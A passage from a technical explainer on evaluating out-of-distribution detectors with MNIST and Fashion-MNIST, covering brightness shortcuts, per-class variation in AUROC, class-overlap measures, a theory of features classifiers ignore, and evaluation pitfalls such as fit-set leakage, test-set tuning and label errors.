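These repairs reduce an image to one number, or a few, derived from its overall likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (K, S and Krishnan, 2026) argues that this discards useful information. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over a whole image from distributions over smaller groups of pixels. The paper's test averages the likelihoods from many of these groups over a batch, then measures the distance between that list of averages and the list the model predicts. It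 needs no known images to set the threshold. In experiments on MNIST and tabular data, it outperformed tests based on overall likelihood and typicality, though it also judges batches rather than single images.

### Telling the datasets apart without recognising anything

Fashion-MNIST images are on average more than twice as bright as MNIST images (0.29 versus 0.13), so a program that only added up the pixel values would separate many of the clothes from the digits without recognizing either. It would make mistakes on dark garments, such as sandals with thin straps, which can leave as much of the image black as a digit does.

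Ren and colleagues' failed likelihood score supports the same conclusion. Reversing its ranking would turn its AUROC of 0.089 into 0.911, so a rule that flags the *most* probable images would beat the softmax score and even the average of twenty classifiers. Because likelihood closely follows the number of black pixels, much of that success could come from counting them. To choose this rule, a developer would have to know in advance that the unseen images would be simpler than the known ones.

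*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* shows that the two datasets are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the 784 pixel values is above a threshold for every image in one dataset and below it for every image in the other. Finding the weights requires images from both, so this isn't a detector for unforeseen input, but it shows that telling the datasets apart doesn't require recognising a sleeve or a loop. The paper also found that a single normal distribution fitted to the pixels was highly competitive with modern generative models. Such a distribution records only each pixel's average and how pairs of pixels vary together.

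Kim and Yoon's results raise similar doubts about what likelihood measures. Their method adds random noise to each test image before computing the likelihood, with standard deviation

(1 − λ) α

where λ is the image's greatest similarity to any training image, measured in the features of a network pretrained on photographs, and α sets the overall strength. Unfamiliar images get more noise and therefore lower likelihoods. The method corrected the inversion in cases such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow nothing but the noise. The pretrained network had judged what was familiar, and the likelihood only measured how much noise there was.

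### A new dataset is not the same as a new category

A digit shown to a model trained on garments belongs to a new category, but it also comes from a different source, with different brightness, line thickness and background. A high AUROC doesn't show which of these differences the detector picked up. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023) tested both a new category from the same source and images from a different dataset. It trained networks on every MNIST digit except 4 and measured the entropy of their predictions, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. The proposed method's average entropy was lowest for the known digits, slightly higher for the held-out 4s and highest for Fashion-MNIST. The small gap between the known digits and the 4s may overstate how well the method detects a new digit, because the known digits were the training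 images themselves.

Detection scores can fall sharply when the unseen classes come from the same kind of data as the known ones. Ren and colleagues trained models on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested them on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.525, down from 0.942 on garments against digits, and the best likelihood ratio scored 0.755, down from 0.994. The networks and data differ too much for an exact comparison, but Ren and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis distance did worse because the known and new bacteria are intermixed in one family tree, whereas the two image sets are "quite distinct".

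OpenOOD and Valdenegro-Toro disagree over whether Fashion-MNIST is near or far OOD for MNIST, and papers that don't use those labels disagree in the same way. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* treats the garments as "unrelated data". *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) reduces the images to their two main features, finds considerable overlap between the datasets, and considers this unsurprising because they "share common patterns".

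These findings are compatible because two sets of points can overlap when projected onto a plane and still be completely separate in 784 dimensions, much as two parallel sheets of paper overlap when seen from above. Whether the datasets are near or far therefore depends on the representation as well as the definition. If "near" and "far" refer to difficulty, it also depends on which dataset is the unknown, since a classifier trained on digits tends to detect garments more easily than one trained on garments detects digits.

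### When nearly every score is perfect

Recent detectors leave little room for improvement on tests of this kind. Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, train a classifier with an eleventh "garbage" class that at first contains only random noise. After each pass through the training data, a second network generates images that the classifier assigns to the various classes. Any generated image whose uncertainty exceeds

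τ = μ + λσ

goes into the garbage class for the next pass. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the uncertainty on the training images, and λ controls how strict the rule is. At test time, the system rejects an image if it lands in the garbage class or if the prediction is too uncertain. Trained on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and tested on a range of other datasets, it had an FPR95 of about zero.

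A result like this is useful mainly as a basic check. Likelihood scores looked reasonable in theory until tests with digits revealed their flaws, and a detector that can't tell a handwritten 7 from a coat has a serious fault. Passing is much less informative, because a detector might pass using only brightness, background or a weighted sum of pixels. Kozyra and Reinert (2026) add in *TASTE* that detecting a change in the data does not show that the change matters for the classifier's task.

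Among detectors that pass, the average AUROC no longer shows which are better, but the variation between training runs still can. Ren and colleagues' two likelihood ratios averaged 0.973 and 0.994, with standard errors of 0.031 and 0.001 over ten runs. The first was far less consistent, so a developer who trains only one model with it can't count on getting the average.

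## Why does the result depend on which class is held out?

A handwritten 9 has a stem like that of a 7 and a left side much like that of a 4, so training a detector on every other digit still exposes it to nearly all the strokes in a 9. A held-out shirt similarly resembles the T-shirts, pullovers and coats in the training set, but a held-out bag has a handle and a box-like outline that no other class in Fashion-MNIST has.

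Reconstruction error can be less effective at detecting a held-out digit that resembles one seen in training. In *Exploring Deep Anomaly Detection Methods Based on Capsule Net*, Li, Kiringa and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify and reconstruct nine of the ten digits, holding out a different digit each time. When they held out 2, the network reconstructed the 2s as a mixture of 1s, 3s, 6s and 7s. The AUROC was 0.97 for a score based on reconstruction error and 0.98 for one based on class probabilities. When they held out 9, the network reconstructed most 9s as 4s. Because a 9 needs little change to become a 4, the error stayed low, and the AUROC for reconstruction error was 0.12 lower than for class probabilities.

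*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) reports the AUROC for each held-out digit with several detectors that train without class labels. The first two detectors in this table, and the last, use reconstruction error, and Glow uses likelihood:

| Held-out digit | Autoencoder | VAE | Glow | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.819 | 0.954 | 0.803 | 0.989 |
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.391 | 0.014 | 0.919 |
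| 2 | 0.843 | 0.978 | 0.624 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.734 | 0.910 | 0.625 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.860 | 0.364 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 0.939 | 0.561 | 0.978 |
| 6 | 0.844 | 0.916 | 0.583 | 0.938 |
| 7 | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.326 | 0.975 |
| 8 | 0.902 | 0.946 | 0.721 | 0.929 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 0.721 | 0.426 | 0.934 |
| Average | 0.677 | 0.839 | 0.505 | 0.955 |

The autoencoder, the VAE and Glow all did worst when the held-out digit was 1, 4, 7 or 9. The paper suggests that models can rebuild each of these from parts of the other nine digits. For example, a 4 laid over a 7 looks like a 9. The normalized autoencoder, which the paper proposes, counters this during training by searching for images that it reconstructs well and raising their error if they don't resemble the training data. The researchers chose its settings using plain grey images instead of unseen digits, and its AUROC was above 0.9 for every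 digit.

The digit 1 is hard to detect for two further reasons. It is a single stroke, so an autoencoder needs very few examples to learn it, as *Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with L2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations* (2018) points out. It also has few bright pixels. If a network gets every bright pixel wrong by 0.2, an 8 with 150 bright pixels has a squared error of 6, while a 1 with 50 has an error of 2, although the network reconstructed both equally badly. Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing the error by the length of the image vector. Glow's AUROC of 0.014 probably has a related cause, since likelihood models assign higher likelihood to images with a lot of empty background.

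### Similar to a known class, or easy to build from several

Similarity to one known class doesn't explain all of these results. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, tested whether a weighted sum of the pixels can separate all training images of one digit from all those of another. This works for 38 of the 45 pairs. The seven exceptions are 9 paired with 4 or 7, 2 paired with 3 or 8, and every pair among 3, 5 and 8.

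The two pairs with a 9 fit the idea that a 9 is hard to detect because it resembles a 4 and a 7. But the plain autoencoder detected 8 best, though 8 appears in three of the seven pairs and no digit appears in more. It detected 1 worst, though 1 appears in none of them. Hajnal's boundaries use labelled images of both digits, whereas a detector has images of only the known digits. It is easy to tell a 1 from a 7 with examples of both, but a network that can reproduce a 7 can also reproduce a 1.

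Results differ widely even with one known digit and one unseen digit. K and colleagues tested all 90 ordered pairs, using digits shrunk to 7 by 7 black-and-white pixels. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the typicality test flagged 62% of single unseen images on average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. With batches of ten images of the same unseen digit, it flagged 94%.

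Which digits are hard also depends on the detector. In *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts*, Qu, Fu and Fan (2025) report that Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.48 when the digit 4 was held out and 0.89 when the digit 5 was held out. Their test was harder than usual because the test digits from known classes had a background colour that was absent from the training data.

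On Fashion-MNIST, Li and colleagues found that reconstruction error and class probabilities both worked well when they held out trousers or bags. Reconstruction error did better when they held out a type of footwear, because the classifier could confidently label a sneaker as a sandal or an ankle boot, while the reconstruction missed details of the sneaker. Class probabilities did better when they held out a type of top. *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) found a similar pattern with sandals as the only known class, where sneakers looked the most normal of the unseen garments.

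An average over held-out classes hides the differences between them. The autoencoder's average was a mediocre 0.677, but it did well when 8s were held out and ranked 87% of the pairs wrongly when 1s were. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports results for each class because a detector with a strong average can still perform unevenly across classes.

### When unseen images lie among the known ones

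Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, ask when this unevenness becomes so severe that the test stops measuring what it should. They held out each class in turn from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They fitted three detectors to the remaining nine classes without using labels:

- the distance to the nearest neighbours
- an isolation forest
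- the local outlier factor, which compares how densely images are packed around a new image and around its neighbours.

They applied each of these to raw pixels and to the codes of a VAE trained on the known images, with the same settings for every held-out class.

A detector can do worse than chance by ranking unseen images as more normal than most known ones, which is called an inversion. Suppose the detector's score is the distance to the nearest training image, and three known test images, a plain T-shirt, a patterned dress and an oddly shaped bag, score 2, 5 and 8. Three held-out shirts score 3, 3 and 4 because they resemble the many tops in the training data. Each shirt scores higher than the T-shirt but lower than the dress and the bag, so the AUROC is 3/9, or 0.33, compared with 0.5 for chance.

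To predict where this will happen, Ascárate and colleagues measure how much the classes overlap in a given representation. For each image, they find the k nearest neighbours among the labelled images of all ten classes and compute the share with a different label:

ℓ(x) = (neighbours of x with a different label) / k

If four of a shirt's ten nearest neighbours are T-shirts, pullovers or coats, its leakage is 0.4. A bag whose ten nearest neighbours are all bags has a leakage of 0. The leakage index is the average leakage over all images, which would be 0.2 for these two. If ten equally large classes were scattered at random, the index would be about 0.9.

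They compare the index with two measures of how the detectors behave. The inversion rate is the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 0.5. Direction instability measures whether the held-out classes agree on which end of the score indicates an unseen image:

direction instability = 1 − max(classes above 0.55, classes below 0.45) / all classes

For example, if six classes have an AUROC above 0.55, three are below 0.45 and one is in between, the instability is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. A class close to chance also raises the instability, because it counts toward neither direction.

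The table below gives the results averaged over the three detectors. Its last column is the standard deviation of the AUROC across held-out classes, calculated from the variances in the paper.

| Dataset and representation | Leakage index | Inversion rate | Within 0.05 of chance | Direction instability | Spread of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
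| Fashion-MNIST, VAE codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, VAE codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Imagenette, VAE codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Each row summarizes 30 AUROCs, from ten held-out classes and three detectors. In pixels, one of the 30 was below 0.5 for Fashion-MNIST and 13 were for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 photographs have a leakage index not far below the 0.9 of random scattering, because only about one in five of a photograph's nearest neighbours shows the same kind of object.

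The index works less well within Fashion-MNIST. Switching from pixels to VAE codes raised the number of inversions from one to seven, while leakage fell slightly. Seven of the 30 AUROCs were within 0.05 of chance, so some of these inversions may be small, but the index did not predict them.

One possible reason is that the index counts neighbours from the held-out class, which are absent from the detector's training data. If shirts formed a tight group in which every shirt's neighbours were other shirts, their leakage would be zero. But if that group lay close to the known tops, a detector trained without shirts would still score them lower than an unusual bag.

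Fashion-MNIST also has the lowest leakage but the largest spread of AUROC in each representation. The choice of held-out class therefore matters at least as much for garments as for photographs. For garments, it mostly determines how easy the unseen class is to detect, whereas for photographs it often determines whether AUROC is above or below 0.5. Because the index is averaged over the whole dataset, it can't show which garments are hard to detect, but averaging the same quantity within each class might.

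### Why reversing the score doesn't help

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.3 with deer held out and 0.8 with trucks held out. Reversing the score raises the AUROC for deer to 0.7 but lowers it for trucks to 0.2. Whether to reverse the score therefore depends on the unseen class, which nobody knows when the detector goes into use.

Flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones wouldn't solve the problem either, because the held-out shirts that scored 3, 3 and 4 are within the known range of 2 to 8.

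Ascárate and colleagues also argue that a better detector would not solve the problem. They say a more powerful method might reach an AUROC above 0.5 on a particular split by exploiting chance links between that dataset's labels and the positions of its images. They conclude that a test with high leakage and many inversions shows how classes overlap in one representation and is poor evidence of a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

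Their experiments don't settle this, because they tested three simple detectors in two representations. On MNIST, the normalized autoencoder removed every inversion without access to unseen digits, so a better detector can sometimes solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, detectors built on classifiers reached AUROCs of about 0.85 in *TriScore*'s six-class test. Inversions therefore depend on the detector and its representation as well as on the held-out class.

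### What a classifier learns to ignore

A classifier learns from labels which differences between images matter. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (since revised) that training also makes the classifier ignore all other differences. If an unseen class differs from a known one only in ways that the classifier ignores, no score based on the classifier's output can detect it.

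They prove this for a linear classifier, whose logits are Wx for an input x and a table of weights W. Let μ₁, …, μ_k be the means of the k known classes. The semantic difference space S contains every direction that can be built from the differences between these means:

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k}

The covariate space consists of all directions at right angles to S. With k training classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions, so a linear classifier trained on six digits would use at most five of the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image.

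The theorem concerns any two classes, known or unseen, whose inputs follow normal distributions with means μ_a and μ_b and a variance of 1 in every direction. If μ_a − μ_b has no component in S, the trained classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both classes, however far apart the classes are in other directions. Any score based on those outputs therefore has an AUROC of 0.5.

Suppose two known classes have means (2, 1) and (−2, 1). They differ only in the first coordinate, so the classifier learns to ignore the second. An unseen class centred on (2, 50) is very far from both, but it gets the same outputs as the first known class. An unseen class centred on (0, 1) is much closer to both, but it lies halfway between them, so the classifier's outputs for it are less confident.

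The proof follows a single weight w during training. If w belongs to a direction in the covariate space, the gradient of the loss is

∂Loss/∂w = Cov(p, x) + λw

where p is the probability of the class that w contributes to, x is the input's value in that direction, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. A positive w should make p rise with x, and a negative w should make it fall, so the covariance should have the same sign as w. Both terms then push w towards zero at every step, and nothing pushes back, because x has the same distribution in every known class and doesn't help to tell them apart.

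The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Each known class follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the class means are linearly separable.
- The average predicted probability is the same for every class throughout training.
- The covariance always has the same sign as the weight.
- The loss consists of cross-entropy and the penalty on large weights.

MNIST violates the first of these because corner pixels hardly vary and central pixels vary a lot. A second theorem covers nonlinear models without assuming normal distributions, but it requires independent inputs and a constant slope within the region it describes. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Long and colleagues call the second theorem a conceptual extension, not a complete account of deep networks.

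They first checked the linear theorem on artificial data with four coordinates. The four known classes had means of (±2, ±2, 2, 2), so only the first two coordinates told them apart. A random rotation then mixed all four coordinates, to stop the classifier from simply reading off the useful ones. They compared each unseen class with the known class at (2, 2, 2, 2), using the softmax score, energy and GradNorm:

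| First two coordinates of the unseen class | Last two coordinates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), same as the known class | (2, 2), (−2, 2) or (−2, −2) | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| (0, 2), halfway between two known classes | (2, 2), (−2, 2) or (−2, −2) | 0.73 to 0.80 |

Moving the unseen class about 5.7 units, from (2, 2) to (−2, −2) in the last two coordinates, made no difference, but moving it 2 units in the first coordinate made it detectable. A nearest-neighbour score on the original inputs should easily detect the larger shift, because the theorem limits only scores based on the classifier's output.

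### The same images with different labels

In an experiment with deep networks, Long and colleagues trained one network to tell apart 100 dog breeds from ImageNet, and another with all 100 breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. They then tested both on 26 breeds that neither network had seen. When the network had learned the breeds separately, 14 of the 15 detectors had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.77, but all 15 were between 0.50 and 0.53 when the breeds were merged. Even the nearest-neighbour score, which uses the network's features instead of its output, was at chance with merged breeds.

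The same reasoning suggests that merging T-shirts, pullovers and coats into one "tops" class would make a held-out shirt harder to detect, because the network could classify the training images without learning about sleeves, collars or front openings.

Another experiment used pictures of the same kinds of object in several styles, such as photographs and paintings. A network trained to name the objects detected unseen objects with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.76. A network trained on the same pictures to name the style scored 0.49 to 0.52.

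In practice, the boundary between the features a deep network uses and those it ignores is less sharp than in the theorem. The network trained on objects should have ignored style, yet it detected a new style, quick line drawings, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.94. Long and colleagues attribute this to a drop in the network's accuracy on familiar objects, from 69% in known styles to 15% in line drawings. The new style had evidently altered features that the network needed to classify objects. When the new style was clip art, accuracy fell only from 71% to 62%, and most detectors were at best slightly better than chance.

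### An illustration with clock digits

The digits on a digital clock illustrate the idea, though Long and colleagues didn't test digits. Each digit has seven straight segments that can be on or off. A 1 lights the two segments on the right, and a 7 lights the same two plus the top one.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained only on the digits 1 and 7, drawn as on a seven-segment display. They differ only in the top segment, so the classifier learns to use only that segment. It therefore gives a 4, which has no top segment, the same output as a 1, and a 9, which has one, the same output as a 7. No score based on the output can detect either unseen digit, even though the 4 has two segments that the 1 lacks.

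If 8, which has all seven segments, is added to the known digits, the classifier can also use the four segments that an 8 has and a 7 lacks: the middle one, the bottom one and the two on the left. A 1 and a 7 have none of these four, a 4 has two and an 8 has all of them, so the 4 is halfway between the known digits in this direction. Changing the set of known classes has given the classifier a chance of noticing the 4, even though the 4 and the detector score are the same as before.

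When the other nine digits are all known, the differences between them cover every segment, so the theorem no longer implies that a held-out 9 is invisible. The 9 is still hard to detect because it differs from a 4 by little more than the top segment. To be detected, an unseen class must differ enough from the known ones in a direction that the classifier uses.

The clock-display illustration shows why two experiments with the same held-out digit can give different results if their known digits differ. It is a simplification, because handwriting is far messier than a clock display and a deep network doesn't compute a weighted sum of pixels.

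### Is the information missing, or does the score overlook it?

A low AUROC for a held-out class can have two causes. The network's features may not distinguish the class from the known ones, or they may distinguish it in a way that the detector score doesn't measure. Long and colleagues propose a separability probe to determine which cause applies. They freeze the trained network and train a linear classifier on its features, using half of the unseen images and an equal number of known ones, labelled "unseen" and "known". The AUROC of this classifier shows how well a straight boundary can separate the two groups.

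The probe is not a detector, since it trains on images of the unseen classes. It serves as a reference for what a detector might achieve with the same features. For a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some of the results were:

| Test images | Probe | Best of ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| NINCO (objects absent from ImageNet's classes) | 0.936 | 0.852 |
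| SSB-hard (classes similar to the known ones) | 0.968 | 0.772 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the known classes) | 0.665 | 0.589 |

ImageNet-V2 is a useful control because it contains no unseen classes, so a good detector should not flag it. SSB-hard, from Vaze and colleagues' Semantic Shift Benchmark, has the largest gap. The features contain most of the information needed to recognize these classes as new, but none of the ten scores used it well. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two sets of photographs were collected, which a probe can learn as easily as differences in content.

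Holding out some MNIST digits would largely avoid that problem, since they come from the same source as the known ones. If a network is trained without 9s, a probe on its features could show whether they distinguish 9s from 4s. If they do, a better detection score would be enough; otherwise the network needs different training.

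## Which mistakes in building or scoring the test distort its result?

A surprising AUROC can come from a mistake in the experiment as well as from the detector or the choice of held-out class. Such mistakes can make a good detector look useless or an ordinary one look better than it is.

### A "held-out" class that stays in the fit set

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents. The detector switches off random parts of a network and measures how unusually the network's features change. The test used memos as the unseen class, but the network had trained on memos, and they were also in the fit set, the data from which the detector learns what counts as normal. The detector correctly scored memos as familiar, and the test counted this as failure.

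After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Two simpler detectors that use distances between features also recovered, with the Mahalanobis score rising from 0.555 to 0.937 and nearest neighbours from 0.634 to 0.924.

If the supposedly unseen class leaks into the training data, the AUROC compares one known class with the rest, and it can still differ from 0.5. A class whose members are unusually alike looks more normal than average, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. A varied class can end up above 0.5, so a leak doesn't always produce a result that looks wrong.

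Balachandran proposes a warning sign that a network was trained on the supposedly unseen class, which can be checked without retraining the network. A linear classifier is trained on labelled examples to separate that class from the known ones, much like Long and colleagues' separability probe. The sign appears if the classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 while the better of the two distance detectors stays below 0.65. The reasoning is that a network trained on a class has learned to set it apart, which makes it easy for the classifier to separate, while a class new to the network is often harder to separate. With newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware as the unseen class, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, but the classifier reached only 0.882, so the sign did not appear.

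Balachandran then tried the sign on 52 cases in which it was known whether a class had leaked, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100:

| Unseen images | Cases | AUROC of the better detector | Warning sign appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class left in the fit set | 20 | 0.25 to 0.78 | 18 |
| The same class, removed from the fit set | 20 | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0 |
| Images from another dataset | 12 | 0.64 to 1.00 | 1 |

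The sign appeared in 18 of the 20 leaked cases and in one of the 32 clean cases. Both leaks it missed involved cats. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, whose broad categories overlap with CIFAR-100's narrower ones. All 52 cases come from four networks, so the rates are less certain than they would be with 52 independent cases. On the same cases, Ascárate and colleagues' leakage index separated leaked from clean with an AUROC of 0.52, about chance, because a leaked class can form a well-defined cluster of its own.

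The first two rows of the table suggest that a more reliable check is to refit the detector without the suspect class and see whether the AUROC rises sharply. The higher AUROC is still not a fair test result, because the network itself was trained on that class. The experimenter has to retrain the network without the class to get a fair result.

This evidence comes from documents, text and CIFAR photographs, not from held-out digits or garments. The same mistake could occur with digits if a researcher removed the 9s from the classifier's training data but computed nearest-neighbour distances to the full MNIST training set. Suppose a typical test 9 is 7 units from the nearest other digit, usually a 4, but 5 units from the nearest 9, and known digits are also about 5 units from their nearest neighbours. The 9s should stand out, but leaving them in the comparison set would lower the AUROC to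 about 0.5. With held-out 1s, it could fall far below that because 1s are more alike.

On MNIST, a low AUROC alone doesn't prove a leak. An autoencoder scored only 0.131 with 1s held out, even though its training data contained no 1s. A labelled reader could probably pick out those 1s almost perfectly, so the warning sign might appear even without a leak. A simpler check is to count the held-out labels in every training and fit set and have the program stop if the count isn't zero.

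This mistake is less likely in cross-dataset tests because the unseen images come from a separate dataset. Balachandran checked 24 common dataset pairs, several with MNIST or Fashion-MNIST as the unseen images, and found the sign only for the same CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10.

### Settings chosen by looking at the held-out classes

Most detectors have settings, such as a threshold or the number of neighbours. Choosing them by their results on the held-out classes inflates the score, even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and chance shifts each measured result independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will average about 0.919. That gain of 0.019 from chance is larger than the 0.010 by which Neal and colleagues' counterfactual images improved on the softmax score on MNIST.

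Choosing a detector's settings on the test images used to be common. Zhang and colleagues name four papers from 2018 to 2021 that did this, and their benchmark suite supplies separate unfamiliar images for choosing settings. Vaze and colleagues left one method out of their main comparison because it had used real unseen images to choose among trained models.

A separate dataset helps only if it differs from the one in the final test. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets:

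1. Train on the known images, such as MNIST.
2. Choose the threshold and other settings with a second dataset, such as Fashion-MNIST.
3. Measure accuracy on new known images and a third dataset, such as notMNIST.
4. Repeat with other choices for the second and third datasets, and average.

Tuning and testing a detector on the same dataset can make it look much better than it is, since a detector tuned to reject clothes may still accept letters.

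The choice of tuning dataset also affects the result. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that the Mahalanobis detector, the best under the usual evaluation, became unstable when tuned on a dataset other than the test dataset. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the ranking of recent detectors can change with the tuning dataset.

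As a remedy, Mondal and colleagues hide some of the known classes during tuning. If the known digits are 0 to 5, a researcher might train one extra network without the 2s, another without the 5s, and so on. The researcher then picks the settings that work best on average for these temporary unknowns, and applies them to a network trained on all six digits. The digits 6 to 9 are used only in the final test. The researcher has to hide enough classes to learn about possible unknowns, but not so many that the extra networks become unlike the final one.

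For detectors with many settings, tuning on temporarily hidden classes worked better than tuning on random noise or slightly altered training images. For detectors with few settings, the approaches performed about the same. The method can't guarantee good settings for every unknown category. Yamaç and colleagues' sparsity penalty helped with one set of normal digits and hurt with another, and a setting tuned on temporarily hidden 2s could also help in one case and hurt in another.

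### Pretrained networks that have already seen the category

Removing a class from the training data doesn't make it unseen if the network was trained on that class earlier. Many detectors start from a network pretrained on a large image collection, and that network may already have learned the features that distinguish the held-out class.

In ImageNet tests by Vaze and colleagues, a vision transformer departed from the general link between accuracy and AUROC, but its pretraining had included categories that the test treated as unseen. For their tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they used a network pretrained on Places, a collection of scenes, instead of the usual ImageNet, because ImageNet contains overlapping classes.

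Pretraining can also expose a network to clothes that the test treats as unseen. ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes include sandals, running shoes, T-shirts and trench coats, so a network pretrained on them has seen close relatives of several Fashion-MNIST classes, though in colour and at higher resolution. Networks such as CLIP, trained on data from the web, have almost certainly seen digits as well.

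It is unclear how much pretraining inflates results on the two datasets. In the one-class setting on Fashion-MNIST, detectors with pretrained networks did hardly better than Yamaç and colleagues' small autoencoder, which trained only on the normal garments. Any unfair advantage from pretraining was small there, or the difference between photographs and tiny grey images cancelled it out.

This problem also affects Balachandran's corrected result. The document network had learned from a large collection of documents, probably including memos, before it was trained on the benchmark. The 0.911 therefore measures how well the detector notices a class missing from the labelled training data, not necessarily one the network has never seen.

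Training from scratch on 28-by-28-pixel images takes little compute and avoids the risk that the network saw the held-out categories during pretraining. Researchers who want a pretrained network can choose one whose training data lack those categories, as Vaze and colleagues did, or at least name the data so that readers can judge the overlap.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous images

MNIST's test set has few wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 100 suspicious images among the 10,000 test digits, and showed each to five people. For 15 images, fewer than three people agreed with the label. In ten of these cases, a majority chose the digit the program had suggested. In three, a majority saw neither that digit nor the labelled one, and in two there was no majority. Counting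 all 15 as errors gives a rate of 0.15%, the lowest of the ten datasets they examined, though the program may have missed some errors.

A wrong label affects the AUROC only if it moves an image between the known and held-out groups. If a share e of the supposedly unseen images are really known ones, and the detector ranks them like other known images, the measured AUROC is

(1 − e) × true AUROC + e × 0.5

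If 0.15% of the images in the unseen group have wrong labels, a perfect detector would score 0.99925 instead of 1. If the known group has the same share of wrong labels, the total loss would be about 0.0015. That hardly matters for a detector that scores 0.95. But the best published MNIST result in the six-digit test is 0.997, and wrong labels could account for up to half of the 0.003 between that result and a perfect score.

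Errors in the training data can do more harm. A 9 mislabelled as a 4 stays in the data when a researcher removes the 9s, so the detector trains on an example of the category it is not supposed to have seen. A nearest-neighbour score is especially sensitive to this error because a single leftover 9 can make similar test 9s look familiar.

Fashion-MNIST has more doubtful images. Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, trained a network on the 60,000 training images and inspected the 180 whose labels had the lowest predicted probability. They kept the original label when in doubt, and still judged 64 of the 180 wrong. Most of these were mix-ups among shirts, dresses, tops, pullovers and coats. Random splits tend to make some of these classes known and hold out others. The 64 are about 0.1% of the training set, but they did not inspect the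 rest.

Other images don't fit the labels. *Overhead MNIST* (2021) had people label 1,000 random Fashion-MNIST images, and seven proved hard to label. Some showed a human model or a garment that was not facing the camera. Others combined a shirt and trousers or showed something outside the ten categories. A detector is right to flag something outside the ten categories, but the test counts a false alarm if the image carries the label of a known class.

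Many more images have a correct label that nobody could be sure of from 784 grey pixels. For *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022), online workers labelled every Fashion-MNIST test image, about 67 times each. The paper used these labels to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, for telling five kinds of clothing (T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts) from the other five classes. If u_i is the share of workers who put image i in the first group, the estimate is

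(1/n) Σ min(u_i, 1 − u_i)

An image that 60 of 67 workers place in the first group adds 7/67, or about 0.10, to the sum. The result was 3.5%.

That figure is probably too high, because workers make careless mistakes that the formula treats as ambiguity in the image. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) found that using labels with such mistakes without correction severely overestimates the Bayes error. However, a test with shirts held out depends on telling shirts from T-shirts and coats, which is harder than telling tops and dresses from shoes, bags and trousers.

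If 5% of held-out shirts looked exactly like known garments and ranked no higher than those garments on average, even the best possible detector would have an AUROC of about 0.975. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) uses the same workers' labels to evaluate ways of estimating the best achievable AUROC. Researchers could also compute the AUROC with and without the test images on which the workers disagreed. A large difference would suggest that the images limit the result more than the detector does.

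### Results from a single training run

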